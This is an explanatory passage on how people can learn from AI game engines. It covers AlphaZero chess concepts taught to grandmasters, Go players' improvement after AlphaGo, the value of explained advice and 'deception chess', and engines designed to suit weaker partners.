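2. Run the search on each position. From the tree, take the line that AlphaZero chose and a line with a lower value or fewer visits, and ignore pairs that are nearly equal.
3. Record the network's activations for the positions along both lines.
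4. Find a direction in the activations that separates the chosen line from the rejected one.
5. Keep the direction only if another network can learn the concept from examples.
6. Discard it if human games already represent it well.

A direction is a list of weights, one for each activation. A position's score for the concept is the sum of its activations, each multiplied by its weight. The method looks for weights that give the chosen line a higher score than the rejected one at every step, and it favours solutions in which most weights are zero.

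Suppose a layer has only three activations, with values of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 in the chosen line and 0.3, 0.7 and 0.2 in the rejected one. The weights 1, 0 and 0 give scores of 0.9 and 0.3, so the first activation is enough to separate the lines. If the chosen line succeeds by avoiding something, such as the loss of a piece, the method reverses the comparison.

One of the layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, so many directions can separate a single pair of lines. To narrow these down, they also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off from it at later moves. The direction then has to fit the whole plan as well as its first move.

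### Teachable to a network and new to people

To test whether a concept is teachable, Schut and colleagues needed a student network that could play chess but hadn't learned the concept. They used earlier versions of AlphaZero's network, from partway through its training. For each concept, they chose the latest version that picked the same move as the finished network in less than 20% of the test positions.

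The student learned to imitate the finished network's move probabilities on positions that illustrate the concept, then chose moves in others it had not seen. Training on these examples helped considerably more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which Schut and colleagues used for comparison. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student matched AlphaZero's choices in new positions illustrating the concept as often as a version with 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play training.

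This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. The paper attributes this to the rule that the student must agree with the finished network less than 20% of the time. Its main text gives no separate threshold for how much the student had to improve. The filter had to be strict because the original set included many known ideas, as well as directions that fitted only one position. But it may also have removed useful ideas that earlier versions of AlphaZero had already partly learned.

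To test for novelty, Schut and colleagues ran positions from grandmaster games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept if AlphaZero's directions reconstructed it more accurately than an equal number of those from the grandmaster games, for every number of directions. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, and fewer than 2% of the original ones passed both filters.

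In this test, "new" means only that human games represent the concept less well than AlphaZero's games do, as measured with AlphaZero's own network. Some players may still know the idea but rarely get a chance to use it.

### A bishop move that prepares a queen sacrifice

In one of the resulting puzzles, White has to choose a ninth move. A grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero plays the bishop to g5 (9.Bg5), where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. Each side has used one extra move, so the position differs from the grandmaster's only in the black pawn on h6.

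The pawn on h6 matters because AlphaZero plans to give up its queen for a knight and a bishop a few moves later, a loss of three points by the usual piece values, and then continue developing its pieces. The pawn's advance has weakened the defences of Black's king, and AlphaZero's line leaves White with the better position. Without the pawn on h6, the same sacrifice would leave White in a losing position.

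Chess players know the individual ideas. They often provoke a pawn move to create a weakness, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen, though usually for an immediate gain. Schut and colleagues think players are unfamiliar with combining the two. A player who rules out losing the queen would see little reason to prefer 9.Bg5.

In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. Their method produces a direction in the network and a set of examples but no description in words, so a person has to work out the shared idea.

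### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues tested the concepts on four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles unaided, studied AlphaZero's lines for them, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's lines | Correct afterwards |
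|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

The 2025 paper gives the last score as 7 of 15, but it also reports a gain of 6 percentage points, which fits 7 of 16. The earlier version, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), gives the score as 44%, which also fits 7 of 16.

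All four improved, but the sample is small. If the training had no effect and each player was equally likely to do better or worse, there would still be a 1 in 16 chance that all four improved. Each score is also imprecise. The second grandmaster's gain of 25 points has a standard error of about 20 points.

The results for individual concepts are mixed too. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. For the concept behind 9.Bg5, the score rose from zero to two out of four puzzles. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because with eight rises, three ties and two falls, the standard error across concepts must be at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant if the 13 results were independent, but they come from only four people.

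The main text describes no control group for the grandmasters. They may have improved partly because they learned from the first puzzles to expect strange answers. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that grandmasters look for unusual moves anyway. A second group that studied AlphaZero's lines from random positions, as the comparison network did, would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

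A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move, so an equally good alternative counted as a mistake. McGrath and colleagues show that AlphaZero's preference can be arbitrary. In the Ruy Lopez, a common chess opening, many experts consider two of Black's replies equally good. Four separately trained AlphaZero networks gave one of these replies prior probabilities of 89%, 2%, 5% and 86% before any search. The full program, which does search, might have been less one-sided. Still, a student who agrees more often with one trained program hasn't necessarily become a better player. Evaluating the grandmasters' moves with a different strong engine would be a useful check.

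The study suggests that world-class players can pick up some of AlphaZero's ideas from examples alone. It did not test weaker players or check whether the grandmasters used the ideas in later games.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers many more players, though nobody chose what to teach them. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has affected elite players, summarises a study by Choi and colleagues, which found that the quality of individual decisions in Go games was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free program based on deep learning became available. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and in less than two years it levelled off about two percentage points higher than before. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

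Improvement after 2017 could have other causes, such as better training in general. The review describes a natural experiment by Shin and colleagues in which Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while players with access did. This makes the programs a likely cause, although military service may also have limited practice in other ways.

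Players could have improved just by memorising the programs' moves. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* compares 300 years of human games with the choices of a program similar to AlphaGo Zero. Human moves have matched the program's more and more often, with a steep increase since 2017. Copying is one explanation, but players who understood the ideas behind the program's moves would also choose those moves more often.

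A third study, by Shin and colleagues in 2023, suggests that players did more than copy. It found that professional players departed more often from earlier play after superhuman programs appeared, and that this novelty was correlated with better decisions. A player who leaves the known sequences early soon reaches positions that neither side has memorised, and has to find good moves without help. But the correlation doesn't show that novelty led to better decisions, and some of the novel moves may have come from a program.

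Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found a smaller effect. The study analysed more than 118,000 games between people, played from 1600 to 2024, and concluded that AI disrupted the choice of opening moves only modestly and briefly. The two findings are compatible, because Beheim's measures use the first two moves of each game, when players have few sensible choices. Most of the ideas they learned from programs would show up later.

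Beheim also gives an example of the harm in following an authority. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, criticised an eighth move that had been growing in popularity and had a respectable win rate. Professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards. Players who trust a program's evaluation in the same way may drop a playable move without finding out whether anything is wrong with it.

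### Advice during a game

Das and Chernova (2020), in *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, tested whether explanations help people play better chess. Their program turned a chess engine's evaluation into short reasons for the moves the engine recommended. In a study over several days, people who received these reasons improved significantly more than people in two comparison conditions.

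Unlike the earlier surveys, this experiment measured how well people play. But its method requires an evaluation built from terms people can understand, and AlphaZero's network doesn't provide one.

Better play doesn't show that people can recognise bad advice. Suppose each position has one right move, which an adviser finds 90% of the time and a player alone finds 60% of the time. A player who always follows the adviser is right in 90 of every 100 positions. If the player reads the adviser's explanations and rejects half of the bad recommendations but also a tenth of the good ones, the player keeps 81 of the 90 good recommendations. The player also rejects five of the ten bad ones and finds the right move in three of those positions. The total is 84, so the explanations have made the player's results worse. To gain from rejecting half of the bad advice, the player would have to reject fewer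 than one in 30 of the good recommendations.

The task is harder still if an adviser wants to mislead. In 2023, members of the online forum LessWrong organised informal games of "deception chess", in which a weaker player took advice from stronger ones, some of whom were secretly trying to make that player lose. A dishonest adviser can recommend a losing move and support it with a line of legal, plausible moves that omits only the opponent's best reply. A player who needs advice is unlikely to find that reply reliably. A few such games cannot establish how often deception succeeds.

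### Who plays the next moves

Even honest and correct advice can fail, because the value of a move depends on who plays the moves after it, as in the counter game. AlphaZero's search evaluates a move as if AlphaZero will also choose the later ones. A person who copies the move and then plays on alone will continue the game differently.

Suppose an engine recommends a sharp move. A player who follows it with the best move on each of the next six turns has a 90% chance of winning, but any mistake lowers that to 10%. A quiet alternative gives a 60% chance regardless of who plays the rest of the game.

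| Chance of finding each of the six moves | Chance of finding all six | Winning chance after the sharp move | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (the engine) | 94% | 85% | Sharp move |
| 93% | 65% | 62% | Sharp move |
| 80% | 26% | 31% | Quiet move |

The engine's estimate of 85% is correct for the engine, but a player who has an 80% chance of finding each move and copies the sharp move has about half the winning chance that the quiet move would have given. Knowing the engine's main line would help only while the opponent followed it. Six turns by each side is also further ahead than masters usually look.

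In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) paired strong chess engines with much weaker ones in two team games. In the first, chance decides on each turn whether the strong or the weak partner moves. In the second, one partner names the type of piece to move and the other chooses the move. A standard strong engine plays as if it controlled every later move for its side, so it can lead its partner into positions the partner will misplay.

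The researchers then built engines that take the weaker partner's play into account. In the team games, these engines did better than a leading engine based on AlphaZero's design, even though they were weaker at ordinary chess. Playing strength and usefulness to a weaker partner are therefore different abilities, at least in these games. The weak partners were programs, so the results do not directly measure how much the new engines would help people.

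The same difference may explain why a grandmaster sometimes prefers another move to AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues note that AlphaZero learned to play optimally, while people can also take advantage of an opponent's limited strength, time or energy. In the 2023 version of their paper, they add that people may choose safer moves. Such a choice counts as an error when players are scored on agreement with AlphaZero, but it can be the right move for the person who has to play the rest of the game.

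A program that advises a player could allow for this by using two policies in its rollouts, one that imitates the player when choosing their later moves and one that chooses the opponent's moves. Its recommendation would then suit the player's current level. In the example, the program would recommend the quiet move to a player who finds each follow-up 80% of the time, and the sharp move once practice had raised that figure to about 93%.
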